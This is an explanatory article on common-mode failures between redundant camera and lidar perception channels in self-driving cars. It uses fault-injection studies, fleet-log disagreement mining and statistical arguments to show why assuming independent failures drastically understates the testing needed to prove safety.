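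Finding one chain may be enough for a repair, because the object can reappear once one branch detects it, but a search for common-mode failures has to find every branch that failed. When Wang and colleagues scored the method on this harder task, its result for camera-lidar fusion fell from about 97% to 78%.

In one of the reported faults, Autoware missed a traffic cone despite having three detection branches. The lidar network sometimes missed the cone because few laser points landed on it, and a validation module could wrongly discard the cone when the network did detect it. A second lidar algorithm, which groups nearby points, also had trouble with so few points. The camera branch accepted an object only if there were lidar points to match, so all three branches depended on the lidar.

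Wang and colleagues found a similar failure with a real test car and a 70-centimetre cone 10 metres ahead. The software detected the cone when they corrected the outputs of the lidar network and the validation module. Developers have since trained the camera detector on more cones and changed how the software combines camera and lidar detections.

Two methods that work differently can also fail together because they use the same sensor data. In another Autoware fault, a cyclist was so close to a car that their lidar points overlapped. The neural network missed the cyclist, and the grouping algorithm merged the cyclist and the car into one object.

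A shared module later in the pipeline can make a working backup useless. Wang and colleagues corrected a camera detector in Baidu's Apollo that had missed a pedestrian, but the fusion module discarded the new detection, so the pedestrian was still missing from the final list of objects. The pedestrian appeared only after they corrected both modules.

Nascimento and colleagues introduced errors even later in the pipeline, in the information that perception sends to the control software, which is equivalent to every perception channel failing in the same way. Such tests can reveal which joint failures would be most dangerous, but not how often they would happen.

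Researchers ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing traffic at one junction, about half of them with errors switched on. These errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision. Missing a vehicle raised the odds about fivefold, and detecting one that didn't exist about doubled them. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

Errors that could last for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. The real difference is probably larger, because each run in the first group had at most a 50% chance of containing an error. Lasting errors matter for common-mode failure because two channels that can't recognise an object are likely to keep missing it as the car approaches.

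The exact figures apply only to this junction. Turning the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while turning them left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues link the difference to features of the scenario such as the direction of traffic. A manufacturer would have to repeat the test on many types of road before deciding which joint failures to prevent first.

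### Searching fleet logs for disagreements

Fault injection tests causes that engineers have already thought of, while recordings from a fleet can reveal others. In disagreement mining, a developer runs both channels on the recordings and looks for moments when their results differ. If the lidar channel reports an object in the lane and the camera channel reports an empty road, at least one is wrong.

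Most disagreements between channels are trivial, such as when one detects a parked car a tenth of a second before the other. Software can filter these out and keep only disagreements that last longer or would have changed how the car drove. Engineers then use a human reviewer or a slower offline model to determine which channel was right, and look for patterns in the errors. Twenty cases in which the camera channel missed a trailer at dusk would suggest adding more such scenes to its training data.

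Like a consistency check between sensors, the method can't find cases in which both channels make the same mistake. If neither channel reports a recumbent tricycle, or both report the same nonexistent object, the software skips the scene.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues found that this blind spot can be large. In their recordings, 22.4% of the objects were missed only by the camera detector, 8.6% only by the lidar detector, and 31.2% by both. A search for disagreements could have found the first two groups but not the third, which made up about half of the objects missed by at least one detector.

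It is also risky to estimate the hidden failures from the visible ones. Both detectors found the remaining 37.8% of objects. If their misses were independent, the share that both missed would be 22.4% × 8.6% / 37.8%, or about 5%, but the true share was about six times that.

To find joint failures, engineers need information beyond the two channels' original results. Some of it may be in the same recording. If both channels detect a van at 15 metres, software can trace it back and find that both missed it at 60 metres. A human driver braking when both channels report an empty road is another clue. A different car may also have recorded the same object from a better angle.

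People can find joint misses by labelling a random sample of recordings by hand, including scenes where the channels agree, but this is slow when the misses are rare. If both channels miss one pedestrian in 100,000, people would have to label 100,000 pedestrians on average to find one case. An offline model is faster, but it shouldn't be the one that labelled both channels' training data, because it may miss the same objects they do.

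Developers should also compare the channels before any shared module combines or filters their results. In the traffic cone example, the camera branch accepted an object only if it also had lidar points. If only the camera detected the cone, the detectors' original outputs would show the disagreement, but the branch's final output might not.

If developers fix only the failures they find when the channels disagree, each channel improves but the joint failures remain. Joint failures then make up a growing share of each channel's failures. This effect made Littlewood doubt that β, which measures that share, is constant.

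## Can testing show that two layers are independent?

The methods in the last section can reveal particular links between two layers, but engineers also need to know how often the layers fail together. If joint failures must be extremely rare, measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes one death per million hours and argue that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer. They therefore aim for at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours.

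A car that makes such an error on average once every billion hours still has a 37% chance of completing a billion-hour test without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a developer needs about three billion error-free hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a fleet of 4,000 cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would take about 330 years to accumulate those hours.

Developers would have to restart testing after any change to the planning software, because the change might introduce a new failure. Perception software is easier to retest. The way a car drives has little effect on what its sensors record, so developers can run new perception software on old recordings. But they would still need billions of hours of recordings and a reliable way to check the software's output against what was really there.

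### Multiplying the results of separate tests

To avoid such long tests, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems based on different technologies. Developers test each one separately, and the car decides by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. A subsystem can miss a danger or report a "ghost", a danger that doesn't exist.

The proposal doesn't require complete independence. Two subsystems' errors are "one side c-approximate independent" if:

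P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

With c = 1, the errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and with c = 5, they coincide at most five times as often as that. The condition is one-sided because it sets only an upper limit.

The vote misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, each pair misses it together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, which gives:

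P(vote errs) ≤ 6cp²

If c = 1, this limit is one in a billion when p is about 1 in 77,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers can test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion.

Mobileye makes a similar argument for its two-channel design. It says that validating each software update takes hundreds of millions of hours of data for a car that fuses its sensors before building a world model, but only tens of thousands of hours for each of Mobileye's channels. In May 2026, Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4 driving. Certifying an approach provides useful outside scrutiny, but it doesn't measure how often the two channels fail together.

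### Why c grows as the layers improve

The value of c is closely related to the failure correlation ρ. If both layers fail with probability p, the joint-failure formula gives p² + ρp(1 − p). Setting this equal to cp² and dividing by p² gives:

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

| Failure probability of each layer | c if ρ = 0.001 | c if ρ = 0.01 | c if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.9 |
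| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

If ρ stays the same while the layers become more reliable, c rises almost in proportion. A developer who assumes a small, constant c is therefore assuming that the correlation falls as fast as the failure rate.

This makes it risky to apply a value of c measured on weak detectors to strong ones. For the camera and lidar detectors that Cao, Jaber and colleagues compared, c was about 1.8 at close range. If each detector improved to one miss in 10,000 and their correlation stayed at about 0.16, c would be about 1,600.

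In the three-subsystem proposal, where p is 1 in 77,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 770. This raises the limit on the vote's error rate from one in a billion to about 770 in a billion. Bringing the limit back to one in a billion would require each subsystem to fail no more than about once in 60 million examples. Testing the subsystems separately to that standard would take hundreds of times more data than the proposal suggests.

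Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small c, but do not measure it. Camera and radar have different weaknesses. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they argue that it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar report ghosts. They count misses and ghosts separately, so these errors need not coincide. They add that a car receiving many ghost reports would slow down, making any remaining error less dangerous.

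These reasons are plausible, but fog also weakens lidar echoes, so both sensors can miss the same distant pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues warn that calibration and software faults can also violate the assumption of independence.

### The choice of time window

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* calculates that if a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each fail on average once in 10,000 hours, both will fail together once in 100 million hours. This would be ten times better than the paper's goal of one failure in 10 million hours.

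The calculation is incomplete because multiplying hours by hours gives square hours. To get a time, an engineer has to decide how close together two failures must be to count as simultaneous. If T is the average time between one channel's failures and w is the length of this window, independent channels fail together on average once in T²/w. The paper doesn't state a window, but its answer implies one hour. The choice matters a great deal:

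| Window | Average time between joint failures, if independent |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 360 billion hours |
| 1 hour | 100 million hours |
| 1 day | about 4 million hours |

A suitable time window depends on how long failures last. A detector may miss a pedestrian for two seconds, while a bent sensor mount can cause position errors for weeks.

With a correlation of 0.01, the average time between joint failures is about a million hours for either a one-second or a one-hour window. That is a hundredth of the paper's figure and falls short of the paper's goal. With a one-hour window, the correlation would have to be below about 0.001 to meet the goal.

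According to the paper, 100 cars could prove a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours within a few months. This is plausible, since 30,000 error-free hours would be enough, or 300 per car. But a channel that passes this test has produced no failures to compare with the other channel's, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the two tend to fail together. The paper also overstates how much driving the alternative would require. It equates 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour with 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million.

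### From 1.5 trillion images to 52 million

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled camera images a developer would need to show that a car's perception was safer than a human driver's. They used German traffic figures for 2019 and a range of assumptions. The most favourable were:

- Human drivers cause one death in 250 million kilometres.
- One image every 10 metres is enough, because images taken closer together are too similar to count as separate tests. This gives 25 billion images per death.
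- The test finds no fatal errors, and 95% confidence is enough, which multiplies the number by three.
- The car should be ten times safer than a human, which multiplies it by ten.
- Perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, which doubles it.

The result is 1.5 trillion images, or 15 billion kilometres of driving. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. With the least favourable assumptions, the number of images rises to 23,000 trillion.

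Two independent networks would need far less testing. The calculation allows one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. If both networks have to fail and their probabilities multiply, each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, since 71,000 squared is about 5 billion. Testing one network to this standard takes about 261,000 kilometres. This is nearly four times 71,000, rather than the three times that would be enough for a single test, because either of the two tests could pass an unsafe network by luck. Testing both networks separately takes 52 million images.

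If the correlation is 0.01, the joint failure rate is about a hundredth of a single network's. Each network may then fail only once in 50 million kilometres:

| Networks | Images needed in the best case |
|---|---|
| One, tested directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two, independent | 52 million |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.01 | 15 to 37 billion |
| Three, independent | 1.5 million |
| Three, with correlations of 0.01 | 1.5 to 5 billion |

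The higher figures in the correlated cases allow for separate test sets and stricter confidence requirements. Even the lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured in their own networks would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten, to about 150 billion images.

These figures also depend on the window used to count joint failures, here one kilometre. Two networks that fail at opposite ends of the same kilometre count as failing together, even though one of them might have detected the pedestrian in time.

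### The cost of proving a low correlation

Before using the figure of 52 million images, a developer has to show that the networks' correlation, ρ, is no larger than about p, the failure probability of a single network. Otherwise, the failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

If the true correlation is zero and a developer estimates it from N pairs of results, the estimate has a typical random error of about 1/√N. For this error to be smaller than p, N has to be larger than 1/p². But p² is the joint failure rate the developer set out to prove, so the test needs about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the best case above, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives about 13.5 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for the direct test.

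Counting joint failures has the same problem. Independent networks that met the target would fail together once in 5 billion kilometres. To show that the true rate isn't twice as high, the developer would have to drive about 7.5 billion kilometres without a joint failure.

An example from Werling and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook the assumption of independence in a small test. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, which gives estimated miss probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000 after allowing for the small sample. If the misses are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the vote directly would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by 99%.

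With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors, the vote would fail roughly three to six times as often. The 1,000 encounters contain only three misses in total, far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Werling and colleagues present this as a first analysis, then model the conditions the sensors share.

### Including dependence in the test plan

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) includes the correlation in its calculation of how much testing is necessary. In a Bayesian analysis, engineers start with a probability distribution for the unknown error rate and update it with test results. The paper's starting distribution assumes very little and has two parameters, a = 0.5 and b = 0. After x errors in t hours, these become a + x and b + t, and the best estimate of the error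 rate is (a + x)/(b + t).

Their target is one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. A single sensor needs 19.2 million error-free hours to have a 95% probability of meeting it. For three identical sensors with a majority vote, the test time depends on the correlation:

| Failure correlation | Test time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The 40-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on a window of 0.05 seconds, the length of one measurement. Independent sensors would rarely err in the same twentieth of a second, so each is allowed one error every 20 hours. But Berk and colleagues explain that low sun or a burst of rain can cause errors in many measurements in a row. With a one-hour window, the same calculation would give about 10,500 hours, even for independent sensors.

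The method shows the effect of correlation, but the engineer still has to supply the value of ρ. Berk and colleagues say that the problem therefore becomes showing that the correlation is low, which they expect to take more test driving. They also assume that every pair of sensors has the same correlation and leave engineers to decide which errors are relevant to safety.

### Using what engineers already believe

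Counting evidence from before the car reaches the road can also shorten a test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a form of conservative Bayesian inference for this. Engineers state how confident they are that the car already meets its design goal. Among the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most cautious conclusion.

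In their example, human drivers have 1.09 fatal events in 100 million miles, and the design goal is a car 100 times safer. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company would need:

| Starting point | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical test, with no prior belief | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

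The comparison with the classical test is rough because "confidence" means something different in that test. Still, strong prior evidence can eliminate most of the driving, but weak evidence makes the test longer.

For a redundant car, the source of the 90% is crucial. If engineers calculated it by multiplying two channels' failure rates, they have already assumed that the channels fail independently, and the shorter road test will do little to check that assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source is a simple safety channel that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But they caution that the safety channel's chance of success depends on the situations the learned software leaves it to handle. Those situations change as the software changes, so an old success rate may no longer apply.

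The method also assumes a constant failure rate. A company can't use this prior belief to claim a lower rate than the design goal, however many miles the car drives without a fatality. A later extension, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

### Concentrating tests on hard scenes

Developers can find joint failures much faster by testing in conditions that make them likely. In the earlier fog example, the camera and lidar both missed about one pedestrian in 20,000 overall, but one in 200 in fog. Testing in fog would therefore find joint misses about a hundred times faster than ordinary driving.

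The developer then has to combine the results according to how often each type of scene occurs:

P(both fail) = sum of (share of encounters × joint failure rate) over all types of scene

Importance sampling applies the same idea in simulation. The simulator generates dangerous scenes far more often than a car would meet them, and the developer gives each result less weight to compensate.

BMW's framework, described by Werling and colleagues, combines several sources of data. Customers' cars, which have older sensors, show how often each scene occurs. A development fleet with the new sensors supplies data on their performance, and test-track experiments cover dangerous scenes that the fleet rarely encounters. Engineers estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, such as a stationary vehicle in the lane, because a scenario can itself be a common cause of failure.

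Multiplying the sensors' failure rates within a scenario still assumes that nothing else links the failures. The failures of Gottschalk's networks remained correlated even among images of similar difficulty. It is safer to run all the channels through the same test and count their joint failures directly.

Scenes that nobody has thought of are a bigger problem. If one type of scene occurs once in a million encounters and always makes both layers fail, the joint failure rate is at least one in a million, however well the layers perform in every other test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that developers can tune a car to pass a fixed set of scenarios without making it safer in similar ones.

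They also object that a simulator may accurately predict the crash rate of one version of the driving software but not of the next. If the new version occasionally does something strange that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not model their reaction. This objection applies mainly to planning. Testing perception in simulation depends on whether the simulator reproduces what makes both sensors fail in a real scene.

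Developers also have to decide which errors to count. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores perception errors by their likely effect on driving, such as how hard the car would have to brake for an object it had missed. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. A correlation calculated from all errors might therefore be very different from one calculated from dangerous errors alone. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding important failures, but not as a replacement for tests in which the car responds to its own perception.

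### Learning from a driverless fleet

A large fleet's crash rate measures the whole system directly, so nobody has to assume that its layers are independent. But 4,000 cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would need 34 years to cover the 15 billion kilometres in Gottschalk's best case. Their software and driving conditions would also have to stay much the same throughout.

A fleet can measure moderate correlations much sooner. Because ρ is roughly the second layer's failure rate when the first has failed, every failure of the first layer tests the second. If the second layer catches 300 such failures in a row, a developer can be 95% confident that ρ is below about 0.01. Suppose the first layer misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and each car meets 100 pedestrians a day. A fleet of 4,000 cars would then produce 300 misses in about eight days.

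To show that ρ is below 0.0001, the fleet would need 30,000 misses, which would take about two years. By then it would have met 300 million pedestrians without a joint miss. That would show, at 95% confidence, that joint misses happen less than once in 100 million encounters, so measuring the correlation separately would save no driving.

Both calculations assume that the developer can identify every failure of the first layer. Shared failures are easy to overlook, as in disagreement mining, and missing them would make the developer underestimate ρ.

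Incomplete logs can also mislead by combining different kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how to assess a checker that either allows a planned path or intervenes. In one of their examples, the checker makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A coarse log would record these only as four failures. They show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic safety claims, even when engineers try to use it cautiously.

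If the checker makes the car brake and no crash follows, engineers can't tell whether the original path would have caused one, even with detailed logs. They have to simulate that path, and the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. Salako and Muhammad also treat successive decisions as independent, which they describe as an approximation at best.

Software updates also complicate testing because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Salako and Muhammad describe methods for carrying over some of that evidence if engineers can justify assuming that the update is an improvement. But even an update that improves both layers can raise their failure correlation. Salako and Muhammad also describe staged deployment, in which a company starts with limited driving and expands as safe operation adds evidence. This limits the harm from an undiscovered joint failure,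 although the first cars must still go on the road before anyone knows how often their layers fail together.
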